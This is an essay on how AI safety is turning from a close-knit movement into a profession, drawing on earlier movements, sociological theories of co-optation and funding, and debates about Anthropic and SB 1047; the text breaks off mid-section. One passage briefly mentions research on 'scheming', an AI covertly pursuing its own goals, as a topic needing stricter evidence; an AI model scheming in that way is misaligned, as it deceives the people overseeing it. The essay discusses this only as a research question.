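# How earlier movements became professions, and what that suggests for AI safety

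## What professionalization means and why AI safety is compared with earlier movements

Professionalization is the process in which paid specialists with recognized training, standards and employers take over work that volunteers or self-taught founders began. Nursing and social work went through it in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, is going through it now. The field began around 2000 as a small network of writers, researchers and donors, many of whom knew one another, and now has salaried jobs in companies, non-profits and government institutes. What does a small, close-knit movement gain and lose when it hires outsiders and adopts professional standards?

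People in the field already face this question at work. An online essay, *AI safety acculturation is neglected*, divides the regulars at one AI safety co-working space into "rationalists" and "professionals". The rationalists were thinking about AI safety before 2022 and know its funders, conferences and canonical essays. The professionals spent years in industry or government before turning to AI recently, and have skills and contacts that the rationalists lack.

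### Movements and professions

A social movement is a loose network that anyone can join, whose members share a cause and act together to change society, largely outside official channels. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier observed that AI safety has no membership procedure, only shared concerns, and left open whether it was a movement or just a collection of worried people and institutions. A profession is an occupation whose members claim expert knowledge, control training and entry, hold one another to common standards, and have persuaded the public to leave certain problems to them.

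Four changes separate a movement from a profession, and people often treat them as one. Paid staff earn their living from the cause, so they have more time for it than volunteers do and more to lose by offending whoever pays them. Formal organization means a board, a budget, written rules and job titles, which help a group outlast its founders. An all-volunteer club can have these too. A credential is a formal sign of competence, such as a degree, certificate or licence, that determines who may do certain work. Jurisdiction is the sociologist Andrew Abbott's term for an occupation's accepted claim to be the one that handles a given kind of problem. For example, people with a toothache go to a dentist by custom, and in most countries it is also illegal for anyone else to drill their teeth.

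A movement can go through some of these changes without the others, and each has its own risk. Salaries can make people dependent on an employer, while credentials can exclude able people who learned the subject some other way. AI safety has many paid jobs and organizations, but it has no licence, and no law or settled custom gives its specialists the final authority to decide whether an AI system is safe.

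### Co-optation and mission drift

Critics of professionalization usually worry about one of two losses. One is co-optation, in which an institution gives its critics a place and they lose the will or freedom to oppose it. Suppose a factory's loudest critic accepts a seat on its safety committee. The critic can now see the accident records and may get some machines repaired. A critic who also keeps objecting in public has gained influence without being co-opted. Co-optation occurs if the critic stops talking to reporters because the committee expects discretion or because the managers have become friends.

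Mission drift is an organization or movement's gradual move away from its stated original aim. It is hard to diagnose because aims also change for good reasons. Franklin Roosevelt founded the American charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. In 1955 a very large trial showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine, which the charity had paid to develop, prevented the disease, and in 1958 the charity turned to birth defects. The vaccine gave it good reason to change, but its employees and fundraisers also had their own reasons to want a new disease to fight.

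So even a clear case can be read as self-interested, and less clear cases are easier to read that way. Commenters discussed this problem under *What just happened?*, a retrospective on AI safety by Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. One pointed out that for people who judge actions by their expected consequences, the evidence is always shifting, so they can change their minds for selfish reasons and believe they are following the evidence. This commenter thought firm rules are harder to bend once a community has formed around them. Another had objected that people can pick convenient rules just as easily. A reasonable check is to ask who gained from the change, and whether the stated reason would have convinced someone who gained nothing.

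### How AI safety grew

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, many of today's prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and his long *Harry Potter* fan fiction with drawing them in. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a web forum for "rationalists", people who try to reason more accurately and act on the results. Universities gave the subject little support, and most academics dismissed it as fringe until quite recently. But the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment in 2003 about a machine that makes paperclips at humanity's expense, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research center at Berkeley in 2016.

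The field's early culture fitted these origins. The essay *AI safety undervalues founders* describes a community that prized rigorous argument, moral scruples and technical breakthroughs by people working alone, and gave less credit to people who built organizations or managed others. Money came largely from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and came to rank AI among its leading causes. Its best-known AI funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

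In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study how this circle turned into a field. They treat it as an "epistemic community", a group that shares both moral convictions and a sense of what counts as knowledge. They identify four ways it spread its ideas, none of which required a university department: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. In the summary of a talk at CITP, Princeton's center for technology policy, Ahmed stressed that members went on to technology companies, academia and policy organizations.

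From the early 2010s, companies offered researchers computing power, pay and prestige that MIRI could not. DeepMind was the first, followed by OpenAI, and in 2021 a group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Others set up non-profits, such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the model-testing group METR, to work quickly without a company's commercial pressures. Governments were the last to get involved. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data study of the field's funding and research, dates the point when government money overtook philanthropy to around 2023, as Britain, Canada and other countries set up institutes and programs.

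Paul Christiano's career followed most of this route. Christiano was posting on LessWrong in 2010 and doing alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) by 2013. Christiano then joined OpenAI, left to found the non-profit that METR grew out of, and became head of safety at the United States government's AI standards center.

### The charge of insularity

Insularity is a group's reliance on its own members for ideas, criticism, staff and money. Transformer argues at length that AI safety is insular. A close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism funds much of the field's training and many of its non-profits. Staff move between funders, AI companies and the groups that test the companies' models, and many of them are also friends, housemates or partners. Much of the research appears first on LessWrong or on a more selective sister site. Authors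 must earn the trust of existing members to join the sister site, and doing alignment research for a living is not enough to get in.

The feared result is groupthink. Transformer cites researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago. The investigators in those experiments badly wanted to find language in apes and read too much into what they saw. The researchers who made the comparison consider scheming a serious risk, and for that reason want stricter evidence for it.

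Insiders have made similar criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists, eight of whom thought the community was too insular. They complained about jargon, too little contact with universities and social scientists, and contempt for researchers who study the present harms of AI. McLean asked them directly about the community's mistakes and did not draw a representative sample, so the count is weak evidence of how common the opinion is. Transformer is also close to the community, since its main funder, as the article discloses, is Coefficient Giving.

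The community's close ties can be defended because they let people share results and judge one another quickly, and for years hardly anyone else wanted to work on the problem. Secrecy also had a rationale. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes the early fear that publicity would set off a race to build the systems that worried the community. That fear had some basis, since Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Frazier found the community too international and too varied in profession to dismiss as insular. But he counted people who merely voice similar doubts about AI, while the charge of insularity concerns the narrower group that hands out grants and jobs.

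The usual remedy is to bring in outsiders and work more like other sciences. Peer review, credentials and long training are slow, but they earn scientists much of the public's trust. AI safety gave them up when it built its own institutions. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* proposes that the field seek out mid-career professionals, give them some reading and a weekend workshop, and pay for their move. A commenter replied that the current obstacles may be useful because they select for commitment, and that a weekend is too short to learn another way of seeing the world.

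In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, experienced applicants and some of the people who hire them described screening questions about values that in practice measured familiarity with the community, through the events and programs a candidate had attended and the vocabulary they used. Such questions can exclude committed people from outside the community and admit people who are familiar with it but care mainly about their careers.

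Other people want to involve a different group of outsiders, the general public. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer of a fear that a popular movement would take up everyone's complaints about AI and drop the risk of human extinction. That would also be mission drift, but caused by widening the movement rather than by employers or credentials.

### Comparisons already in use

People in AI safety often argue about such choices by pointing to older movements. The best-known example is a short post by Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, in response to the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, a series of essays on whether to pause or slow AI development. Ngo described two futures. In one, AI safety resembles early hacker culture. The people who know most about the newest models gather in its spaces to trade ideas and build things for fun, and when the public demands regulation, many competent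 people are ready to staff the institutions. In the other, AI safety resembles environmentalism as Ngo saw it. It reaches more people but drives away the most capable researchers, treats despair as proof of seriousness, and obstructs useful work as environmentalists obstructed nuclear power. Its regulations have many gaps because the movement cared more about making a statement than getting the details right.

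Ngo called both pictures exaggerated and disclosed a job at OpenAI. One critic replied that the opposite might happen. The enthusiasts might make slow progress on research while drawing more talent into building dangerous systems, and a movement like environmentalism might win national laws and enormous investment, as climate campaigners had for clean energy. Ngo answered that the critic was looking at results, whereas the post was also about the psychology of the people involved. A former organizer of school climate strikes objected to the portrayal of environmentalists, saying that the strikers had told everyone to listen to the scientists, but conceded that their opposition to nuclear power had been foolish. Much of this disagreement is about history, and the participants argued mostly from impressions.

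The hacker and environmentalist futures that Ngo contrasts differ in the culture people bring to their jobs, not in whether they are amateurs or professionals. The hacker future ends with its members in official posts, and the environmentalist one could have a large paid staff or none.

Others have used environmentalism to ask how closely a movement should associate with an industry. Daniel Filan, one of McLean's interviewees, said that if people worried about the climate had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something had gone wrong. He also thought it hard to tell whether pressure from inside or outside works better. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* describes environmentalists who accept fossil fuels and try to make them cleaner. It counts them as part of the fossil fuel world and says they might go to the same parties as the drillers.

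By 2026 Ngo had also come to worry about co-optation. *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* describes how researchers who joined OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in the name of safety ended up speeding AI development. One of Ngo's main examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety-minded researchers, including Christiano, did much to develop it. Ngo thinks it helped make ChatGPT a success, while Christiano thinks it mattered little to that success. Ngo also admits to having once downvoted a post that criticized the community's silence about AI companies, probably for fear of alienating OpenAI, which is close to a first-hand description of co-optation. Readers of Ngo's earlier retrospective disputed the separate question of whether the world would be safer had these researchers stayed out, and some argued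 that other companies would have built the same systems with less care.

Comparing AI safety with six earlier movements is one way to check these impressions. In each movement, a small group of founders worked on a technical or medical subject, and they or their successors later gained salaries, official standing, or both.

- Bioethics took shape in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, when theologians, philosophers and doctors began to question medical research and care, and its practitioners later took posts in hospitals, universities and companies.
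- Psychoanalysis grew from a circle that met weekly in Sigmund Freud's Vienna apartment from 1902 into an international profession with training institutes and, from the 1920s, formal requirements for entry.
- The atomic scientists organized in 1945 to bring the weapon they had built under civilian and international control, and an arms-control community of government advisers and analysts followed them during the Cold War.
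- Environmentalism in the United States had clubs from the 1890s and a mass following by the first Earth Day in 1970, after which its national groups hired lawyers, scientists and lobbyists.
- AIDS treatment activism began in earnest with the founding of ACT UP in New York in 1987, and within a few years patients and their friends had learned enough science to sit on federal research committees.
- Computer hacking began as a pastime at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1960, and from the 1990s companies and governments hired hackers to find the flaws in their own systems.

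## The case that professional status brings trust and lasting influence

Defenders of professionalization point out that most movements fade. Volunteers get tired, change jobs or have children, and a group that depends on its founders' friendships rarely outlives their interest. But laws and institutions change slowly, so a movement that wants to shape them must still exist years later, when officials draft rules and seek advice. Those officials can seldom judge a technical argument, so they rely on signs of expertise such as degrees, published research and a record of sound advice. Defenders argue that professionalization gives a movement this trust, and also helps it last and get results.

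People who hold this view can accept that salaried staff may care no more than volunteers do, and that they sometimes grow timid. They can reply that members can still push a timid organization to be bolder as long as it stays open.

### Why some grievances produce lasting movements

The main academic support for the influence view is resource mobilization theory, which the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald developed in the 1970s. American sociologists had usually explained movements by discontent, saying that people who suffered a wrong came to agree on its cause and banded together. McCarthy and Zald pointed out in *The Trend of Social Movements in America* (1973) that this explanation fits the 1960s badly. Americans had become much richer since the Second World War and should have had less to complain about, yet movements multiplied. There was no general surge in political participation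 either, since voter turnout stayed close to its 1950s level. McCarthy and Zald thought the bigger change was in the money and staff behind movements. Foundations, churches and government were paying for activism, and full-time employees were doing work that members used to do.

In their later article, *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) assumed that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement. If so, discontent cannot explain why only some causes get lasting movements. They looked instead at money, labor, facilities and legitimacy, and at the organizations that collect them. The economist Mancur Olson had shown why collecting them is hard. If a campaign wins cleaner air, people who did nothing for it breathe that air too, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Organizations can overcome this by giving active supporters something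 others don't get, such as friendship, a wage or a career.

Some people support a movement even though they would gain nothing directly from its success. McCarthy and Zald called them "conscience constituents", such as the white Northern liberals who backed the civil rights movement in the South. These supporters tend to have more money than the people they want to help, so a movement of the poor may come to depend on them. An organization that appeals mainly to them needs few volunteers and can do most of its work with paid staff.

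Several of the article's predictions favor the influence view. McCarthy and Zald expected older organizations to outlast newer ones through a movement's rise and decline. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, for example, already had a system for raising money from distant supporters when interest in civil rights surged in the 1960s. McCarthy and Zald also expected richer organizations to hire more specialists, because lobbying, accounting and fundraising take skill. They expected large movements to offer careers in which people move between campaign groups and sympathetic universities, churches or government agencies.

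McCarthy and Zald's theory explains how movements get resources and survive, but it does not settle whether they keep their aims. It assumes that an organization acts as though its own survival came first, which is also what critics of professionalization fear. McCarthy and Zald considered conscience constituents, supporters who don't stand to benefit directly from a movement's success, fickle because they have other causes to support. They also called the theory partial and drew mostly on left-wing American groups.

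Later research has been mixed. The reading guide for *Soc 924*, a sociology course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, rates some of the 1977 hypotheses as clearly wrong and others as quite useful. It also lists a study by Marshall Ganz of two organizations that tried to unionize California farmworkers between 1959 and 1966. The one with more resources failed. The other, the United Farm Workers, succeeded, and Ganz credited its leaders with better information, stronger motivation and more inventive strategy.

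In *Replacing Members with Managers* (2011), McCarthy, Edward Walker and Frank Baumgartner examined the fear that groups run entirely by staff would crowd out groups with members. They reported that this had not happened among American peace, women's and human rights organizations. Membership groups had instead provided a base from which people founded the staff-run ones.

### Staggenborg's study of pro-choice organizations

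In 1988 the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg published a study of what professionals do when they run a movement's organizations. She compared thirteen groups that campaigned for legal abortion in the United States, some national and others based in Illinois. She distinguished formal structure from leadership by people who make a career of running movement organizations, though earlier writers had often conflated them. The two often coincide because such professionals tend to formalize the groups they join.

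Formal structure helped abortion-rights groups survive. This was difficult after 1973, when the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade* and many supporters thought they had won. The best-known group, NARAL, began in 1969 as a campaign to repeal abortion laws. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* recounts that NARAL became more professional and formal after *Roe*, which helped it keep going and use lobbying and lawsuits. Attacks by abortion opponents also kept supporters active, so NARAL's structure only partly explains its survival.

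Professional leaders and formal procedures also made it easier for groups to work in coalitions, partly because a group with paid staff can send someone to meetings. Professionals also supported volunteers rather than simply replacing them. Kleidman's 1994 review of this research, *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, notes that the professionals Staggenborg studied made volunteers more effective, and kept them active for longer, by coordinating and training them. It also cites the Highlander Folk School and the pacifist Fellowship of Reconciliation, small organizations that taught future civil rights leaders the methods of nonviolent protest.

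Some of Staggenborg's findings count against the influence view. She distinguished professional managers from "entrepreneurs", the people who found movement organizations, often without pay. Managers mostly join existing groups and rarely start movements. She thought they usually cared a great deal about the cause, but volunteers and entrepreneurs tended to invent the new tactics. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences in the Online Abortion Rights and Antiabortion Movements* (2012) also links professionalization to survival, but to less innovation in tactics and strategy. The abortion rights movement's greatest victory, *Roe*, came while many of its groups were still informal and some were using street theater and direct action. Judges decided that case, so it is hard to know how much any of the campaigners contributed.

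A smaller case fits the same division of labor. Holland (2004), in *Movement Professionalization*, followed a community group in Knoxville, Tennessee, from its founding in 1982 to 1999. In its first year the group pressed the county into keeping a health program for poor people, and it then helped stop the city from closing six fire stations. It did both before hiring its first organizer in 1984. The group declined after that organizer resigned. Around 1990 it went almost a year without paid staff, and volunteers kept it going but could not take on new campaigns. It recovered under a new paid director. Holland concluded that staff had strengthened the group's membership, budget and campaigns, even though most of its money came from large foundations.

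That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Holland sat on the group's board, and many of the former members she approached declined to be interviewed. The decline after the first organizer left may also mean the group had come to depend on one employee. The early period was also not purely amateur, because the founder was doing community organizing as an employee of the local legal aid office.

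Holland quotes the sociologist Doug McAdam, who thought career activists matter most when a movement is struggling and they keep its tradition alive for the next generation. This is probably the best-supported claim in the case for professional influence. The evidence that professionals help start movements or win their first victories is much weaker.

### How young fields grow

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examines how several fields of research and advocacy got started, to find lessons that a funder could use. Luke Muehlhauser, who had earlier run MIRI, wrote it for Open Philanthropy. He took candidate fields from histories of philanthropy and colleagues' suggestions, then chose mainly by how closely a field resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as of mid-2016 and whether good histories of it were available.

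The main finding was that nearly all the obvious methods have been tried and often work. Funders who want a new academic field can pay for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centers, while those who want a new advocacy community can pay for student clubs, local meetings and popular media. Bioethics, the case Muehlhauser studied most closely, grew largely through the academic methods.

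Other cases show how much a field's success depends on its supporters. Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, succeeded through decades of investment in academic work and in spreading its ideas. But those ideas also benefited large corporations and their owners, who could afford to fund them, and Muehlhauser doubted that the strategy would work as well without such backers. A few funders of the conservative legal movement criticized their own strategy, changed it and then succeeded, which shows that a small group of donors can correct its mistakes. Environmentalism and animal advocacy relied much more on many small donors.

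Two of the cases, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, are warnings. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposal to build machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule. Advocates of both courted the public before they had done much scientific or technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighboring fields. Muehlhauser thought it plausible that the resulting hostility had stunted both fields.

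Some scientists were hostile to cryonics and nanotechnology. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology, whose members study the effects of cold on living things, adopted a rule that let it exclude people who froze the dead for later revival. Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous with a popular book in 1986 and published a full technical treatment only in 1992. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley later argued publicly that the molecular assemblers Drexler had described could not work. It is harder to show that better manners would have helped, since both fields made extraordinary promises and many scientists may have stayed away simply because they did not believe them.

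Muehlhauser acknowledged that these findings were tentative. Apart from bioethics, the investigations were quick and impressionistic. Even the bioethics account came from reading or skimming a few published histories, and Muehlhauser warned that it might be substantially wrong. The choice of cases is also a weakness, because fields that appear in histories of philanthropy are more likely to have succeeded. The study can therefore show that workshops and fellowships often preceded growth, but not how often funders paid for them and no growth followed.

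### Experts or a popular movement

In AI safety, the view that professional status brings influence matters most in the argument over whether to build a mass movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht argued that the field already had a reputation for expertise and genuine public support for regulating AI, and that a movement built by the field's own funders would endanger both.

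Part of the argument is that specialists can drop an outdated demand more easily than a movement can. AI changes quickly, so useful policies change too. Leicht thought that a campaign to halt development at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would already have been unworkable by 2025. But supporters who joined a movement because of such a demand may see dropping it as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. The risk of an AI catastrophe has no such public measure, so a movement would find it harder to resist the drift into other complaints about AI that Leicht feared.

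The rest of Leicht's argument concerns credibility. In 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht believed that public opposition had swayed the senators because it looked spontaneous. If AI safety funders had organized it, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as manufactured. Experts would lose credibility too, because opponents would blame them for whatever the protesters said. Leicht acknowledged research suggesting that radical groups can help moderates, but only when the public sees the two as clearly separate, which shared funders would make unlikely.

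People who want a movement reply that persuading officials has been tried and is losing to industry lobbyists and an unsympathetic administration. They also say that public support matters at elections no matter who organized it. Leicht's example supports them, because by that account popular feeling moved the senators, not expert advice. An example from McCarthy and Zald supports them too. When Congress was considering Medicare, public health insurance for older Americans, the American Medical Association said that the elderly were not complaining about their care. A lobbying group created by the trade unions then organized older people to campaign for the bill, which became law in 1965. Organizers had plainly built that support, and this does not seem to have ruined the campaign.

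Leicht replied that politicians care about a few thousand activists only as a sign of what many more voters think, and that recruited activists are a poor sign. This objection is weaker when the public plainly has a stake, as older people did in their medical bills. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether many voters would care about the loss of control over AI if nobody organized them. Leicht doubted that this fear alone could sustain a movement, and preferred separate groups with narrower concerns, such as artists worried about copyright or workers worried about their jobs. Leicht's model was Encode, a youth advocacy group that had made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse imagery.

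## The case that professional status tames a movement

Critics of professionalization can accept that paid staff keep movements alive, but they object to what the surviving movements do. A movement that depends on employers, funders or government contacts may come to serve them, even while its members remain sincere and its budget grows. The classic version of this argument is about a party that had set out to overthrow capitalism.

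### Michels and the iron law of oligarchy

In the early 1900s the sociologist Robert Michels was active in Germany's Social Democratic Party, then the largest and richest socialist party in the world. The party promised to make Germany democratic, and its members elected their own officers. Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that a small group of officials still controlled the party, and that this would happen in any large organization. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy" (rule by a few).

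The argument starts with workers' need to organize, because a single worker is helpless against an employer. But ten thousand people cannot meet to debate every decision, as Michels observed in *Oligarchy*, so they choose delegates. Early labor groups gave their delegates very little freedom. Some English unions picked them by lot or in rotation. Italian farmworkers required written permission signed by every member before their representative could negotiate wages.

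Over time the work gets harder. Delegates need to know labor law, speak in public and deal with tax and foreign policy, and few people can learn all this after a day in a factory. The organization therefore hires specialists and trains more of them. The German party opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual work.

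Specialists are hard to replace, which gives them power over the members who elect them. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in Italy's Chamber of Deputies resigned because they disagreed with the party's members about a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels thought such resignations looked humble but worked as threats.

The last step is a change in what officials want. In *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, Hugo Drochon (2020) explains that party employees relied on the party for their income and no longer lived like the workers they represented, so they began to put the party's survival ahead of its program. Later writers call this "goal displacement", in which an organization stops being a means and becomes an end. Michels thought it explained why Europe's socialist parties, which needed their national governments' tolerance to exist,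 failed to oppose the First World War. He believed the officials were well-meaning, not corrupt, and that the needs of the organization changed what they did.

Michels's mentor, the sociologist Max Weber, read the book before publication and sent him objections that critics still use. One was that leaders can be more radical than their followers, as the Bolsheviks later were. Michels assumed that German workers wanted a revolution and that officials were holding them back, but Drochon cites evidence that most members preferred better living conditions to revolution. If so, moderate leaders were giving them what they wanted. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) credits Michels with sharp insights into bureaucracy but finds serious flaws in the iron law.

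Michels probably identified a common tendency rather than a law. AI safety never had a mass membership for its leaders to betray, so his claim that a few people end up ruling an organization matters less to it than his claim that an organization can start to put its own survival ahead of its aim.

### Piven and Cloward on disruption

Michels believed that the weak had to organize despite the dangers. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, two American scholars who had worked with the welfare rights movement, doubted that they had to. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), they argued that poor people win concessions through disruption, such as strikes, sit-ins and riots, because officials can ignore letters and petitions but not a stopped factory or an ungovernable city. In their account, disruption works best when an economic crisis or a shift in voting has already divided the people in power.

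Piven and Cloward thought that organizers tended to waste these moments. They signed up members, elected officers and arranged meetings with officials, which took energy away from the protests. Once the protests stopped, officials had little reason to concede anything more. Scholars argued about this throughout the 1980s. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of slides for a university sociology course, they broadly concluded that organizations tame movements but sometimes help them win, depending on the movement and its circumstances.

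The argument applies best to people whose only leverage is to stop cooperating. Specialists also have leverage when officials need their knowledge, and they may lose it if they refuse to attend meetings.

### Selection, dependence and changes of outlook

Critics often use "capture" for several different processes. One is selection, in which funders and employers choose people who already agree with them. Suppose some campaigners want to ban a chemical and others want only warning labels, and a foundation that prefers labels funds the second group. A few years later, that group has a staff of twenty, while the group that wanted a ban has run out of money. The movement has become more moderate even though no one in it has changed their mind.

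The Ford Foundation showed this kind of preference in its grants in the late 1960s. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, it favored established organizations working in education and law, and gave its largest grants to the National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). Funders can also favor particular methods. A bibliography from Open Philanthropy describes a study of how foundations helped create forest certification in the 1990s as an alternative to timber boycotts.

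Dependence is different because it changes what people do after they have been given money, without having to persuade them. In 1960 the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), a new civil rights group, planned a conference with money from the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The federation considered one of the speakers, Bayard Rustin, too radical and threatened to withdraw the money. SNCC dropped Rustin, and the conference's organizer left the group as a result. Barker (2010), in *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*, tells the story as part of a socialist critique of philanthropy.

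Financial dependence can also redirect a whole organization. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) studied the NAACP's records from 1911 to 1940. In its early years the NAACP treated lynching and mob violence as the most urgent problem facing Black Americans. By 1925 it was badly short of money and had no large donor for its work against this violence. A left-wing foundation, the Garland Fund, then offered the largest grant the NAACP had ever received, on condition that it fight segregated education. A joint committee gave the fund a strong say in how the NAACP spent the money. Francis calls this "movement capture" and argues that funders have the most power when an organization is young or nearly broke.

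Francis argues that the NAACP's leaders had chosen a priority other than education, and that a funder overrode their choice. The obvious objection is that the education campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools and one of the movement's greatest victories. Francis does not claim that a campaign against violence would have achieved as much.

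The remaining process is a sincere change of outlook. People who work with officials or engineers every day hear their reasons, adopt their vocabulary and come to like them. Eventually they may see the problem as their colleagues do. This process is the hardest to judge because it feels like learning to the person going through it, and sometimes it is. For example, a campaigner who joins a safety committee may discover that an old demand was unworkable.

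Only this last process requires anyone to change their mind. Selection changes who has a job, and dependence changes what people are willing to say or do in it. So even if a movement's staff truthfully report that their beliefs haven't changed, that isn't evidence that the movement has kept its independence.

### Jenkins and Eckert on the money behind civil rights

In 1986 the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested these ideas on what they called Black insurgency, the wave of protest that included the civil rights and Black Power movements. They asked whether outside money had started the movement, and whether that money had then co-opted or channelled it. They combined newspaper records of protests and other movement events, from the 1950s to 1980, with figures on what foundations and other outside donors gave to civil rights organizations.

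Protest grew before funding did, so the money had not started the movement. This counts against McCarthy and Zald's explanation of the 1960s. A later study by Jenkins and Abigail Halcli, which Barker quotes, found only four foundation grants to social movements in 1953, worth $85,700 in total. It concluded that foundations mostly reacted to protests already happening.

*Organizational Issues* summarizes the 1986 study as finding that donors gave mainly to the more moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and that this money pushed the movement's organizations toward moderation. Funding fell after 1973, when disruption had already declined. This fits Piven and Cloward's view that the powerful attend to the poor only while the poor are causing trouble.

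Jenkins and Eckert called this "channelling" because simple co-optation did not fit the rest of their evidence. Some donors gave to groups they knew were militant, apparently because they wanted to support them. The money also did not seem to distract the wider movement from the more militant Black Power agenda. Donors had helped the moderate organizations grow and last longer, without necessarily turning any radicals into moderates.

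Other writers have accused foundations of something more deliberate. *Black Liberation and the Foundations of Social Control* argues that foundations cultivated a Black elite to absorb the movement's leaders and demands into the existing power structure. In *The Political Logic of the Non-Profit Industrial Complex*, Rodriguez cites Robert Allen's argument that foundations' support for moderates made it easier for the state to repress radicals violently. Both accounts require evidence about what foundations intended or what their grants made possible. Channelling requires much less, because it can result from many donors each giving to the groups they like best.

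The timing of grants shows that donors did not create the movement, but it does not show what the funded organizations would have done with other donors or with none. Barker also suspects that funders influenced when grassroots campaigns succeeded, even if they did not start the campaigns.

### Donations from Anthropic's staff

In early 2026 Anthropic was worth $380 billion. Its co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and many employees also held valuable shares. Some of this money seemed likely to go to AI safety groups, including some that test Anthropic's models or propose rules for it. One writer in the effective altruism community argued that these groups would no longer be able to call for constraints on the company.

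Donors would not need to demand anything, because people who work at Anthropic would naturally see more value in groups whose tests feed into its voluntary safety policy than in PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. Groups that took the money would then have salaries to protect. The writer thought that capture begins when a group depends too much on its donors to publish a finding that threatens them, even if it has not yet made one. A research institute that a drug company pays to evaluate its drugs has this problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest.

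The best reply is that people normally fund what they believe in, and Anthropic's employees do not all believe the same things. Some may support the company's critics, just as some pharmaceutical employees give to critics of their industry. Governments and foundations with no ties to effective altruism are also spending more on AI safety, and groups with several funders can risk offending one of them.

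The writer acknowledged these points and made predictions for the next five years. If the worry is right, money from Anthropic shares should exceed 40 percent of the funding for AI safety non-profits, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. Slow growth would be ambiguous, because donors might find those groups' work unconvincing. But the civil rights grants suggest that donors' motives may make little difference to the field, since donors can choose honestly and still leave it with fewer people asking for limits.

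### Whether safety researchers sped up AI

Another critic made a complaint like Ngo's, that safety-minded researchers sped up AI, about Anthropic's founders, arguing that they had in effect been "moderate accelerationists" while at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the team behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to a book by the journalist Karen Hao, he wanted OpenAI to enlarge its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He proposed training GPT-3 on ten thousand chips when researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. In 2020 several future founders of Anthropic also published research on "scaling laws", which describe how models improve with more data, computing power and size. The critic thought this research had shown competitors what to invest in.

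The researchers expected someone else to build such models anyway and hoped a lead would give them time to make the models safe. The critic replied that nobody else was trying on that scale. Google's leaders adopted a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model only after ChatGPT alarmed them.

Anthropic argues that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need to work with those models. In 2022 Dario and Daniela Amodei said the company should stay close to the frontier without racing ahead or adding to the hype. Its supporters also hoped it would set an example for competitors. In 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and removed what many people had understood as a commitment to pause under certain conditions. It argued that if it held back alone, less responsible companies would take the lead.

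The early history is weak evidence for the capture view. Amodei's team wanted larger language models partly so that people could discuss human values with them, and it seems to have believed in this plan before it had Anthropic's interests to protect. The plan may have been a mistake, but that would not show that the team had been captured.

The 2026 revision is closer to what Michels described. German socialists defended their party's organization by arguing that socialism could not be achieved without it. They may have been right, and Anthropic may be right that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier. But the same reasoning could justify almost anything that keeps the company competitive. One safeguard is for the company to say in advance when it would stop, as many people thought the earlier policy had done.

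### The call for a mass movement after SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that AI safety advocates supported as a moderate measure. It would have required only the developers of very large or expensive models to publish safety plans, hire outside auditors each year, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down. Several leading AI companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

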